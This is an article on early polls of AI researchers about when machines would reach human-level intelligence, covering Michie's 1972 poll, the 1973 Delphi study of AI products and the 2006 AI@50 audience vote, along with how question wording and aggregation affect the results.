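# Early polls of AI experts and the 2006 AI@50 poll

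## What a poll of AI experts asks, and how to read the answers

Polls of experts in artificial intelligence (AI) collect researchers' opinions on when machines will match human abilities and, in some cases, on what would follow. The oldest known poll dates from 1972. More came from the mid-2000s onwards, including audience votes at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College in July 2006. The conference marked fifty years since a summer workshop there that historians usually treat as the founding event of the field.

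Some of the wording in these polls goes back to the proposal for that workshop. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), John McCarthy of Dartmouth, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories proposed that ten people spend two months on the subject. They based the study on a conjecture: that people could, in principle, describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough to build a machine that simulates it. They hoped for "a significant advance" on at least one problem, such as getting machines to use language, within a single summer, but gave no date for simulating intelligence as a whole.

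The organisers of the 2006 AI@50 poll turned the conjecture into a question about time. They asked voters for the earliest date at which machines would "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints the question. A voter could accept that such machines are possible in principle and still answer "never", believing that the work is too hard or that nobody will want to finish it.

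### Famous predictions

Before 1972, the record consists of predictions that individuals chose to make. Herbert Simon, one of the first AI researchers, said in a 1957 talk that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. Minsky said in 1961, aged 33, that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and in 1967 he expected the problem to be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good stated his forecasts more carefully. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a date between 1972 and 1989. This estimate assumed that people would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. By 1970 his estimate had moved to about 1994, give or take ten years, for a machine far beyond any human intellect.

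These examples come from *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser checked the original texts of many well-known predictions and found that the early optimism was real, but that writers often exaggerate it by quoting badly.

For example, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able, within twenty years, to do "any work that a man can do". The sentence is part of an argument about comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party does the work at which it is relatively best. Simon expected people to keep jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, face-to-face service and some kinds of problem solving, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant a fully human-level machine. The doubt is reasonable, but comparative advantage can keep people employed even when machines could do every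 job, and Simon did write that the machines would be technologically capable of it.

The other case is worse. Darrach (1970), *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted Minsky as promising a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that his group had demonstrated nothing to Darrach because it was changing computer systems at the time. The article also misspells the name of the robot, Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". These problems don't prove that Minsky was cautious in 1970. He remembered thinking that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest source Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing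 that view dates from 1981. The 1967 passage is better evidence of Minsky's optimism because he published it himself.

Even if every quotation were accurate, a collection of famous predictions would be a poor guide to what the field thought. Most early AI publications contain no forecast, and a researcher who expected slow progress had little reason to write one down. The doubters who spoke up are less often quoted. Shannon wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, after Minsky had offered bets on what an IBM computer would eventually be able to read, John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Later collections are also unrepresentative. Of 65 published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined, about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, one circle of futurists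 from the 1990s, or a single series of interviews.

A poll partly fixes this. The organisers pick a group, ask everyone in it the same question, and count all the answers, including those of people who would never have volunteered a date.

### Intervals and probabilities

Organisers have mostly used two kinds of question. An interval question offers a few ranges of years and the respondent ticks one, so an audience can answer it in seconds. The AI@50 poll's question about every aspect of human intelligence offered "within 10 years", "between 11 and 25 years", "between 26 and 50 years", "more than 50 years" and "never".

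A probability question takes more effort. In a questionnaire of 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that there would be a machine able to do the work of "most human professions" no worse than a typical person. For each probability, respondents could pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never". They were to assume that no great disaster would interrupt science.

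An invented respondent shows how much an interval question leaves out. Suppose that a researcher at the 2006 conference believes there is a 10% chance of such a machine by 2030, a 50% chance by 2060 and a 90% chance by 2150. A probability question would record all three figures. An interval question forces the researcher to squeeze them into one tick. If the chance builds up evenly between the stated years, starting from zero in 2006, the researcher's belief spreads over the five options like this:

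| Option in 2006 | Calendar years | Chance, in this researcher's view |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | to 2016 | about 4% |
| Between 11 and 25 years | 2017 to 2031 | about 7% |
| Between 26 and 50 years | 2032 to 2056 | about 33% |
| More than 50 years | after 2056 | at least 45% |
| Never | | at most 10% |

The researcher's answer can depend on how the question is worded. Asked "When will machines be able to do this?", the researcher will probably think of the even-odds year, 2060, and tick "more than 50 years", which is also the option with the largest share of the probability. If the question instead begins "The earliest that machines will be able to do this", many people would take "earliest" to mean the first date that is at all realistic. For this researcher that might be 2030, the 10% year, which falls in "between 11 and 25 years". The same belief would then produce a tick two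 rows higher in the table. Another person with that belief might read "earliest" as "the first time it happens", which amounts to asking when, and tick "more than 50 years".

Another respondent who puts the even-odds year at 2400 would also tick "more than 50 years". Someone reading only the totals could not tell the two respondents apart or see how sure either was. Muehlhauser makes the same complaint about the 1972 poll, whose organisers do not seem to have asked for confidence levels.

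### Turning many answers into one number

Reports of polls usually give the median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. Some also give the mean, or ordinary average. If five people answer 2030, 2040, 2045, 2060 and 3000, the median is 2045 and the mean is 2235, which is far from every answer. Answers in real polls are skewed in the same way, because they can't be earlier than the present but can be a thousand years later. In Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, the median year for a 50% chance was 2040 and the mean was 2081.

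A "never" answer can't be included in a mean, but it can be included in a median by ranking it after every year. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of both figures. This can hardly matter at the 50% mark, where only 7 of 170 respondents chose "never". At the 90% mark 28 did, about one in six, so the published median of 2075 describes only those who thought the probability would reach 90% at some point.

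Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, used another method for a large survey of published researchers. Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, showing how the chance rises over time, and then averaged the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the chance that person i gives to the event happening by year t, the group's curve for n people is

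F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the headline year is the one in which F(t) reaches 50%. Later writers often call that year a median, but it is not the middle one of the respondents' own 50% years. Under this method a person who expects the event never to happen does not drag the date off to infinity; the flat curve just holds the average down a little.

### Who was asked, and who answered

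The response rate is the share of invited people who answered. Müller and Bostrom got 170 answers from 549 invitations, or 31%. Grace and colleagues got 2,778 from 18,459 working email addresses, or 15%, which they consider normal for a survey of that size. A low rate is a problem only when the people who didn't answer think differently from those who did. The results then misrepresent the group they are supposed to describe, which is called a selection effect.

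Organisers select a poll's respondents when they decide whom to invite, and respondents can select themselves when they decide whether to answer. One of Müller and Bostrom's four groups had attended conferences on "artificial general intelligence", the label used by researchers who want the field to return to building machines of broad ability. That group made up 20% of the people invited but supplied 42% of the answers, because 65% of its members answered, compared with 10% of the members of a Greek AI association.

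Refusals can bias the results the other way. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." If other sceptics felt the same, the dates would come out too early. Müller and Bostrom tried to check for this by pressing 28 people who had not replied, and got three more answers. These gave no sign that the majority who had not replied expected later dates, but three answers are too few to settle much, and someone as opposed as Dreyfus would presumably have ignored the second request too. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by paying $50 for a response and keeping the invitation vague about the topic, so that people with strong views would not be more likely to respond. Their own checks found no large bias.

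### How the wording moves the dates

A framing effect is a change in the answers that comes from the form of the question. The best-documented one in this field comes from two ways of asking about probability. Organisers can fix the probabilities and ask for years, as Müller and Bostrom did, or fix the years and ask for probabilities ("How likely is it within 20 years?"). The invented researcher's answers would agree, since "50% by 2060" answers both. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports a survey of 2016, notes that the two forms are logically equivalent apart from sampling different points on the same curve, but respondents gave later dates when the years were fixed. In a 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), timelines were 57% shorter with fixed probabilities. In 2023 Grace and colleagues found that an even chance of machines outperforming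 people at every task was 17 years away (2040) under one form and 34 years away (2057) under the other.

The most likely explanation is that many respondents haven't already worked out how probable each date is, so they estimate on the spot, starting from whatever number the question supplies. Nobody knows which form gives more accurate dates. Grace and colleagues give each form to half their respondents and weight the results equally. Müller and Bostrom used only the form that draws earlier dates, so the gap between their 2040 and a later date from Grace and colleagues is partly due to how the questions were asked.

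A second effect is larger and harder to explain. Grace and colleagues asked some people when unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, which they call high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They asked others when machines could do the same for every *occupation*, which they call full automation of labour. Since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks, the second date should not be much later than the first. But the survey's estimates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Other differences between the questions may explain some of the gap. The occupations group first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue undisturbed. The researchers say they do not know what caused the gap.

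The term HLMI can mislead readers because it doesn't refer to the same level of machine ability in every poll. Müller and Bostrom had already used it for their easier standard, which was the ability to carry out most professions as well as a typical person.

### Opinion and prediction

A poll directly measures the opinions of those who answered, on the day they answered, about the question as they understood it. Müller and Bostrom likewise aimed to "gauge the perception", not to obtain well-founded predictions. Knowing those opinions is useful, and if organisers put the same question to a similar group a few years later, they can also see whether opinion has changed.

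Inferring the date of the event from the answers requires a further assumption, that the respondents are good at this sort of forecasting, and the answers alone cannot support it. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI but have no known special skill at prediction. The respondents also disagree so widely that most of them must be wrong. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add that nobody has a track record on this question, so there is no way to identify the good forecasters.

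The usual defence is that the average of many rough guesses can be close to the truth even when most of the guesses are bad. Grace and colleagues raise this possibility, and it holds in some other settings. But it depends on some guesses being too high and others too low, and researchers who trained on the same methods and read the same papers may well be wrong in the same direction.

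## The 1972 poll of computer scientists and the 1973 Delphi study

The earliest known poll on human-level AI appeared in *Nature* on 23 February 1973. It took up one graph and a few sentences near the end of a long article by Donald Michie, who headed the machine intelligence department at the University of Edinburgh. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) gave the opinions of 67 British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to, the machine intelligence field". Of those who answered the main question, about a quarter expected a computer with adult human intelligence within 20 years and about a third expected one in 20 to 50 years. The rest, more than two in five, thought it would take longer than 50 years.

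Michie regarded the poll as a stopgap. He wanted an objective way to predict how fast machine intelligence would develop and how it would affect society. Since none existed, he wrote, one could only collect samples of subjective opinion.

### What the poll asked

Four of the questions were about timing. Respondents estimated the number of years before:

- a computing system "exhibiting intelligence at adult human level"
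- "significant industrial spin-off"
- contributions from machine intelligence to the study of the brain
- contributions from the study of the brain to machine intelligence

The two questions about the brain reflect Michie's idea of the field. He compared it to aerodynamics, which most people associate with aeroplanes but whose laws also apply to birds. He wanted a theory of intelligence that would hold for both brains and machines, so an exchange of results between the two subjects would be a sign of progress.

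Most respondents expected success to enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. About half of those who replied called the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs negligible.

Michie's article does not define "adult human level", so one respondent may have imagined a machine that could hold a conversation and another a machine that could do any job. His graph shows answers at only five points (5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years) and has none for "never", so someone who thought human-level AI impossible either chose "more than 50" or skipped the question. The "more than 50" group may therefore include both people who expected the machine in 2030 and people who did not expect it at all.

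### Who ran the poll, and the meeting at Lake Como

Michie wrote only that the poll had taken place "last year". He did not say who ran it, how the organisers chose the 67 or how many other people they approached, so nobody can calculate a response rate. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a web summary of the poll, leaves open whether Michie ran it himself.

Archival evidence suggests that he did. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, describes a meeting that Michie organised at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, from 11 to 15 June 1972. The Rockefeller Foundation funded it. Michie gave the participants two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last, presumably to see whether the discussions would change their minds. It asked them to estimate, on a scale from five to fifty years, when machines with "intelligence approximating that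 of adult humans" would exist. It also asked about industrial spin-off, human culture (with "unaffected" as a third possible answer) and a takeover. Powell treats the poll of 67 as a later use of the same questionnaire.

If that is right, Michie probably drew on people he knew. He mostly invited friends and colleagues from a small circle of AI researchers to Lake Como. The ten participants included John McCarthy, one of the proposers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, and researchers from IBM, Xerox and Mitsubishi. The only one from outside computing was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, who came as a "lay assessor". The director of the villa thought the group badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers".

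The meeting was about the social implications of machine intelligence. The participants worried that people would hand over decisions to machines and lose control of systems too complex to understand. They also listed "aids for political megalomaniacs", new techniques of mass persuasion and cut-throat competition between countries. In his *Nature* article, Michie imagined a city where computer networks ran the telephones, sewage, police and banks, and the inhabitants depended on systems that nobody fully understood. He suggested auditing computer programs and writing other programs that could explain them. One benefit he hoped for was a return to variety in manufactured goods, because intelligent factories could make single items to order, as craftsmen once did.

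The participants were much less willing to act on these concerns. McCarthy said that it was "too early to speculate", and the group signed a statement that the field needed more time to develop. Powell calls this disingenuous, since they had just spent several days speculating, and argues that they were partly protecting their funding. If most researchers thought human-level machines were more than 20 years away, as the poll suggests, it was not absurd to put off planning for them. But mass persuasion and incomprehensible control systems, which were also on the participants' list of risks, did not require a machine with adult human intelligence.

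Michie had reason to worry about money. The applied mathematician James Lighthill had reviewed British AI research for the government and recommended moving funds from "building robots" to industrial and biomedical applications. He was especially critical of Michie's work. His report came out in 1973, but he had submitted it in 1972, and Michie knew what to expect. In February 1972, Michie wrote that Lighthill "should either (1) be for us, or (2) get with it". The British government later ended its support for AI research at all but two universities, according to a history of the field that Muehlhauser quotes.

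Powell suggests that the dispute may have changed the agenda at Lake Como. In April 1971 Michie had proposed a meeting about threats alone, including unemployment and military dangers. By the time it took place, the participants were also supposed to identify good applications. The timing is consistent with Powell's suggestion, but Powell also notes that the British and American governments were then cutting funds for basic research generally, which would have encouraged any researcher to talk about applications. After the meeting, Michie sought £4,000 for a two-year study with the same group, despite Balfour's warning that the others showed little interest. He tried and failed to arrange another conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976.

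### Percentages or counts?

Later writers have published different results for the question about human-level AI. Michie printed only a graph. Muehlhauser reports that 27% of respondents expected human-level AI in 20 years or less, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. He took these figures from a table of the same results in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973).

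From their own reading of the graph, Müller and Bostrom give 0% for 5 years, 1% for 10 years, 17% for 20 years, 19% for 50 years and 25% for more than 50 years. These figures add up to 62, so they cannot be correct percentages if each person gave one answer. They make sense as numbers of people, because 62 is just below the 67 who took part.

The table from 1973 allows a check. If Müller and Bostrom's figures are counts, they should give roughly the same shares as Muehlhauser's percentages:

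| Expected wait | Müller and Bostrom's figures, read as people | Share of 62 | Muehlhauser's percentages | People, if 60 answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 18 | 29% | 27% | 16 |
| 20 to 50 years | 19 | 31% | 32% | 19 |
| More than 50 years | 25 | 40% | 42% | 25 |
| Total | 62 | 100% | 101% | 60 |

The shares are close, and they match after one small correction. Nineteen people out of 60 is 31.7% and 25 out of 60 is 41.7%, which round to Muehlhauser's 32% and 42%. The other 16 are 26.7%, which rounds to his 27%. All three round up, which explains why his percentages add up to 101. Müller and Bostrom therefore almost certainly printed counts with percentage signs, and they seem to have read the point for 20 years about two people too high. If so, seven of the 67 did not answer the question.

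The mistake makes long timelines look much rarer than they were. A reader would conclude that a quarter of respondents expected to wait more than 50 years, but about 42% did.

### Were early researchers overoptimistic?

AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s have a reputation for promising intelligent machines within a couple of decades. In *Michie and overoptimism*, Katja Grace (2015), who later led the large surveys of published researchers, uses the 1972 poll to question how far this reputation should extend. She puts the poll's median at fifty years, or 2022, whereas the median in most of the later surveys she knew of was only thirty to forty years away. The 1972 respondents were no more hopeful than their successors, even though they had seen far fewer years of disappointing research. Grace also observed that, as of January 2015, almost three quarters of their forecasts were for dates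 still in the future.

She considers whether these computer scientists were unusual, and replies that there are hardly any others to compare them with. A collection of forecasts by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, contains only eleven other predictions from before 1980. A twelfth entry, listed as a survey by Firschein and Coles, is a duplicate of Michie's poll. By her count, 63 people answered Michie's question, so if the two groups disagree, the eleven are the outliers. The eleven also chose to make their predictions publicly, and public predictions tend to be more optimistic.

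The size of the gap between the 1972 poll and later polls is less certain than Grace's comparison implies. She takes a tick at 50 to mean about 50 years, though she notes that someone who expected 35 might have rounded up. Muehlhauser takes it to mean anything between 20 and 50 years. The median respondent is in this group on either reading. If the 19 people in the group were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014. Measured from the date of each poll, that is the same as or only slightly later than the later polls' estimates.

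Her main point still holds after this adjustment. The poll is good evidence against the idea that AI researchers have always said "twenty years", because only 16 of about 60 said so in 1972. The result is even more striking if Michie recruited mainly from his own circle, since people who had devoted their careers to intelligent machines had good reason to be hopeful. However, some of the 67 were only "close to" the field, and they may have given later dates than the AI researchers did, but nobody can separate their answers from the rest.

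The poll is weaker evidence of what researchers thought before 1972. Grace accepts that they may have been extremely optimistic in the very early days. Muehlhauser dates the peak of the hype to between 1956 and 1973, and found that most researchers had recognised the difficulty of the problem by the early to mid-1970s. The poll came at the end of that peak, when some researchers were still optimistic. Minsky predicted in 1967 that success would come within a generation, which meant by some time in the 1990s. Most respondents expected it later, but about a quarter were at least as optimistic as Minsky.

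In his own article, Michie listed seven abilities that a general system would need, such as making plans, recovering from errors and learning from past failures, and wrote that each already existed in some experimental program. He thought that complete but very primitive systems were "not very far off", but gave no date for raising them to near-human performance. He also argued that a trip to the tobacconist would be harder for a machine than guiding a spacecraft to the Moon and back. Engineers could describe the spacecraft's world with a few equations and prepare a routine for every likely event, whereas on the way to the shop the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked.

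### The Delphi study of 1973

While the 1972 poll asked about one distant goal, four researchers in California asked experts about particular products. Oscar Firschein and Martin Fischler worked at the Lockheed Research Laboratory, and Stephen Coles and Jay Tenenbaum at the Stanford Research Institute. They presented their study at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 1973 and described it for engineers in a 1974 IEEE Spectrum article, *Intelligent machines are on the way*.

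They began by dividing AI into research areas and thinking up 21 products that might come out of them. They tried the list on a workshop of engineers in San Francisco, asking them to play consultants to an imaginary company, International Artificial Intelligence Products, Inc. The company had hired some of the best people in the field and now had to decide what to sell. The workshop agreed that at least 13 of the products, including a machine that would use the eyes and brain of a living animal, were feasible and likely to be available within 15 years.

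Alongside the workshop, 41 AI experts took part in a Delphi study. The Delphi method, which came from the research organisation RAND, is a survey in several rounds. The experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, the organisers send them a summary of the group's answers, and each expert can then change an answer or add a comment. Anonymity is meant to let people express unpopular views without embarrassment. This study had three rounds, which took each expert about five hours in total. For each product, Firschein and colleagues asked when a prototype would exist, when a commercial version would follow, and how possible and desirable its applications and social effects were.

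The article in IEEE Spectrum gives the expected dates for prototypes and describes what machines could do at the time:

| Product | State of the art in 1974 | Prototype expected |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification by voice, fingerprint or face | Systems could rarely tell apart more than 50 to 100 people | Late 1970s |
| Universal game player that could learn a new game as a person does | A separate program for each game | By 1980 |
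| Automatic diagnostician that takes data directly from patients | Programs that accepted symptoms and test results and suggested a diagnosis | About 1980 |
| Industrial robot with hand-eye coordination | Preprogrammed robots without feedback, for jobs such as spot welding | About 1980 |
| Order taker that understands spoken questions | A catalogue of about 500 items | About 1980 |
| Robot tutor close to the level of a human teacher | Teaching programs that could take unexpected questions from students | Early 1980s |
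| Automated intelligence system that monitors incoming data and draws conclusions | People had to select and encode the data by hand | Early 1980s |
| Talking typewriter that takes dictation at normal speed, with no more errors than a human typist | 50 to 100 words, spoken one at a time | Mid-1980s |
| Computer-controlled artificial organs | Experimental pacemakers with feedback control | Mid-1980s |

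All of these dates lie within about a dozen years of the study. Some of the products needed only improvements to existing machines, but the talking typewriter and the robot tutor needed much more. The researchers explained in the same article that a computer could not divide continuous speech into words unless it knew the structure of the language and often the meaning too, and that language was still too poorly understood for anyone to program such knowledge except in narrow subjects. To show how much a listener has to know, they described a car running over a toy in a driveway, using "it" to refer first to the accident, then to the toy and finally to the driveway. The forecast for the typewriter therefore assumed that somebody would largely solve one of the field's basic problems in about ten years.

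The four researchers also described weaknesses in their method. Some experts who disagreed with the questionnaire thought revising it wasn't worth the effort and answered half-heartedly. The experts also rated their own expertise so the organisers could give more weight to those who knew most about a product. But real experts tended to be modest and novices to overrate themselves, so most ratings ended up near "moderately expert", which gave the novices too much influence. The researchers tried to correct the ratings with another forecaster's technique, but did not believe the problem had a valid solution.

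Experts who move towards the group's answer after seeing the feedback between rounds may have learned something from it, or they may just not want to disagree with the group. Agreement at the end of a Delphi study is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who answered independently, as the respondents to the 1972 poll apparently did.

The experts' views on social effects were more mixed than their views on dates. They thought it very possible that the talking typewriter would displace secretaries or change their work. They were more doubtful that artificial organs would greatly lengthen human life, or that game-playing machines would draw people away from television. The four researchers themselves worried that governments would use identification systems to watch their citizens, and that household machines offering conversation and companionship would reduce contact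 between people. They proposed a review board, like those in medicine, to set safety standards for robots in homes and streets. Aird & Berlis' *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, a law firm's blog post about the 1973 paper, lists eight applications the researchers considered potentially dangerous, including computer psychiatry, mobile robots and the robot tutor.

The two studies used different questions, so the same person could have given both kinds of answer. In 1972 only about one respondent in sixty expected adult human intelligence within ten years, while a year later the experts expected several impressive machines by then. Powell quotes the Delphi paper's phrase "strong mood of optimism", but Firschein and colleagues themselves wrote that machines were "still remote" from anything as complex as human thought.

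This limits what Grace's argument can establish. By 1972 most researchers had given up short timelines for human-level AI, if they had ever held them. Many may still have been too hopeful about individual abilities such as understanding speech, and a poll about human-level AI would not reveal that. The four researchers suspected as much. They warned of a tendency to overestimate what is possible in the near future and underestimate the longer term, and they repeated a critic's comparison of AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree and believes he has covered part of the way to the Moon.

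### No further polls until 2005

Michie expected the study of AI's social effects to take several years, and hoped that technical progress would give it a firmer basis. He remained interested in forecasting, and the Delphi paper was the only preliminary reading he recommended for a course he later proposed at Edinburgh. But no one seems to have repeated the poll. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the timing of human-level AI until 2005.

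The most likely reason is that, as Muehlhauser found, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive in the medium term, partly because the failure of the early predictions had embarrassed the field. Enthusiasm returned in the early 1980s, but mainly for "expert systems", programs that imitated a specialist's decisions on one narrow task, such as configuring orders for computers. Senior researchers were still nervous. At a 1984 panel discussion, Drew McDermott warned that inflated expectations could bring on an "AI Winter" and urged his colleagues to discipline themselves.

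Individual forecasts were almost as rare as polls. The collection Grace used contains only three made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. Both men estimated the computing power of the human brain and worked out when computers would match it. Three forecasts by two people using the same method are very weak evidence of what their colleagues believed.

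## The 2006 AI@50 poll

On 13 July 2006, the first day of the AI@50 conference, the audience voted on how soon machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "more than 50 years", 50 chose "never", and 23 chose a shorter time. The organisers did not publish the results, and for years most readers knew the vote only from second-hand accounts, which give the wrong number of questions, leave out the number of voters and use slightly different wording.

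### The conference

James Moor, a professor of philosophy at Dartmouth, directed the conference. The other members of his steering committee were Carey Heckman, who also taught philosophy there, and Brock Brower, who wrote about AI. Moor (2006) wrote in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* that the conference aimed to celebrate the 1956 workshop, assess how far AI had come since then, and project where it was going or should go.

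The college paid part of the cost, and two private foundations contributed. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, gave $200,000, according to *AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs*, an article in the student newspaper, The Dartmouth. DARPA wanted a report in return. According to a 2007 copy of Wikipedia's *AI@50*, the report had to assess whether the challenges of 1956 had turned out easier or harder than expected, and record what the participants believed the main challenges of the next 50 years would be. Audience votes would have been an easy way to collect such beliefs, although it isn't clear that the organisers held them for that purpose.

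Five participants in the 1956 workshop came back. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had helped write the original proposal. The other three were Oliver Selfridge, Ray Solomonoff and Trenchard More. The younger speakers included the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and Peter Norvig of Google.

DARPA also paid for young researchers to attend. In the printed programme, Dartmouth College (2006) counted twenty-five and called them "young post docs". Moor later described them as "several dozen graduate and postdoctoral students", and Müller and Bostrom call them graduate students.

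The speakers reported plenty of progress. Daniela Rus of MIT pointed out that there had been no robots in the modern sense in 1956, whereas by 2006 robots were vacuuming homes, travelling over Mars and driving themselves across the Mojave Desert. But the speakers disagreed about how to reach human-level AI. McCarthy still favoured programs that reason by formal logic. The mathematician David Mumford argued that methods based on probability had been displacing logic for fifty years. Pat Langley thought that AI would reach human level only if researchers went back to studying human psychology, while Norvig was happy with methods that did not resemble it. He gave the example of a program that translated between Arabic and English with reasonable accuracy, although nobody on the research staff spoke Arabic. In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, a short history he wrote that year, McCarthy concluded that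 there was still no "well accepted plausible plan" for reaching human-level AI.

### How the audience voted

Audience members voted with wireless devices supplied by Turning Technologies, an Ohio company. Dartmouth College thanked the company in the programme for a system "used extensively during AI@50". According to Müller and Bostrom, the organisers asked the audience 39 multiple-choice questions: 12 on the first day, 17 on the second and 10 on the third. Müller attended and gave a paper on the last afternoon.

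Moor's report on the conference, published in December 2006, has a section on predictions for 2056 but does not mention the votes. Müller and Bostrom later obtained the results from Moor and Heckman and printed three of them, all from the first day. They do not explain why they chose these three, and the other 36 remain unpublished.

Question 3 asked for the earliest date at which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Question 6 asked for the earliest date at which people would understand the architecture of the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. The organisers explained "architecture" as "how its organizational control is structured". Both questions offered the same five answers:

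| Answer | Question 3: simulating human intelligence | Question 6: understanding the brain's architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 votes (5%) | 12 votes (11%) |
| Between 11 and 25 years | 3 votes (2%) | 15 votes (14%) |
| Between 26 and 50 years | 14 votes (11%) | 24 votes (22%) |
| More than 50 years | 50 votes (41%) | 44 votes (40%) |
| Never | 50 votes (41%) | 15 votes (14%) |
| Total | 123 votes (100%) | 110 votes (101%) |

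Question 5 was like question 6, but about "the basic operations (mental steps) of the human brain", and it had its own set of answers:

| Answer (shortened) | Question 5: understanding the brain's basic operations |
|---|---|
| Today | 5 votes (6%) |
| Within 10 years | 11 votes (12%) |
| Within 25 years | 9 votes (10%) |
| Within 50 years | 19 votes (21%) |
| Within 100 years or more | 26 votes (29%) |
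| Never | 19 votes (21%) |
| Total | 89 votes (99%) |

Two of the totals differ from 100% only because of rounding. The answer ranges for question 5 overlap, since anything that happens within 10 years also happens within 25, and "within the next 100 years or more" covers every possible date. Voters presumably picked the narrowest range that fitted their view.

### The "seven-question poll"

Writers who did not have these tables described the poll differently. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a magazine article about their own survey, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) mentioned "a seven-question poll" of a "handpicked group of academic AI researchers". AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014) also gives seven questions, calls the poll "seemingly informal" and says the number of voters is unknown. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, last revised that page in December 2020, several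 years after Müller and Bostrom published the counts.

AI Impacts took its information from a web page that later became inaccessible, even in an archived copy. Meg Houston Maker, a blogger who took notes at the conference, probably wrote the page. The 2007 copy of Wikipedia lists her posts, some of which summarise talks. Seven others are titled "First Polling Question" through "Sixth Polling Question" and "Final Polling Question".

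The simplest explanation is that Maker wrote about seven of the 39 questions and later readers took her selection for the whole poll. If she gave only percentages, those readers would not have known the number of voters. The word "final" doesn't quite fit this explanation, because it suggests that whoever named the posts thought the series was complete. Perhaps the organisers gave a few questions more prominence than the rest. Either way, both accounts describe the same vote on human intelligence. The second-hand versions give 41% each for "more than 50 years" and "never", which matches 50 votes out of 123 (40.7%).

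The wording changed too. Goertzel and colleagues and AI Impacts both leave out the word "earliest" and give the question as "when will computers be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence?" For voters who took "earliest" literally, "more than 50 years" meant that machines would not be able to do this by 2056 even if research went unusually well. So the shorter wording makes the audience look, if anything, slightly less sceptical than it was.

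It is fairer to call the poll "informal" than "seven-question". The organisers clearly planned the voting, since they arranged for special equipment and prepared 39 questions. But they polled whoever was in the room, and nobody has published how many people there did not vote, so no response rate can be calculated.

AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), which compares a dozen surveys, also misstates the date in its summary. Its table correctly lists the AI@50 median as more than 50 years away, that is, after 2056. But the summary, at the top of the same page, puts the medians of two surveys "in the 2050s", and one of them has to be AI@50. The median answer had no upper limit, yet the summary places it within a few years of 2056.

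### Where the middle vote falls

The median voter did not expect such a machine by 2056, whether or not the "never" votes are counted. Of the 123 votes, 23 were for 50 years or less, 50 were for "more than 50 years", and 50 were for "never". In that order, the median is the 62nd vote, which was for "more than 50 years". Without the "never" votes, 73 remain, and the median is the 37th, which was also for "more than 50 years".

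Counting the "never" votes does affect how long after 2056 the median might be. With them, the median is the 62nd vote overall, which is the 39th-earliest of the 50 votes for "more than 50 years". Without them, it is the 14th-earliest of the 50. If, purely for illustration, the dates these 50 people had in mind were spread evenly over the century after 2056, the median would be about 2133 with the "never" votes and about 2083 without them. The voters had no way to give a date, so the real dates could have been much closer together or much further apart.

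Only 23 of the 123 voters (19%) chose 50 years or less, and nine of those chose 25 years or less. Of these nine, six chose "within 10 years" and three chose the next range. The six may have meant their answer, but with numbers this small, a few joke or mistaken votes would produce the same pattern.

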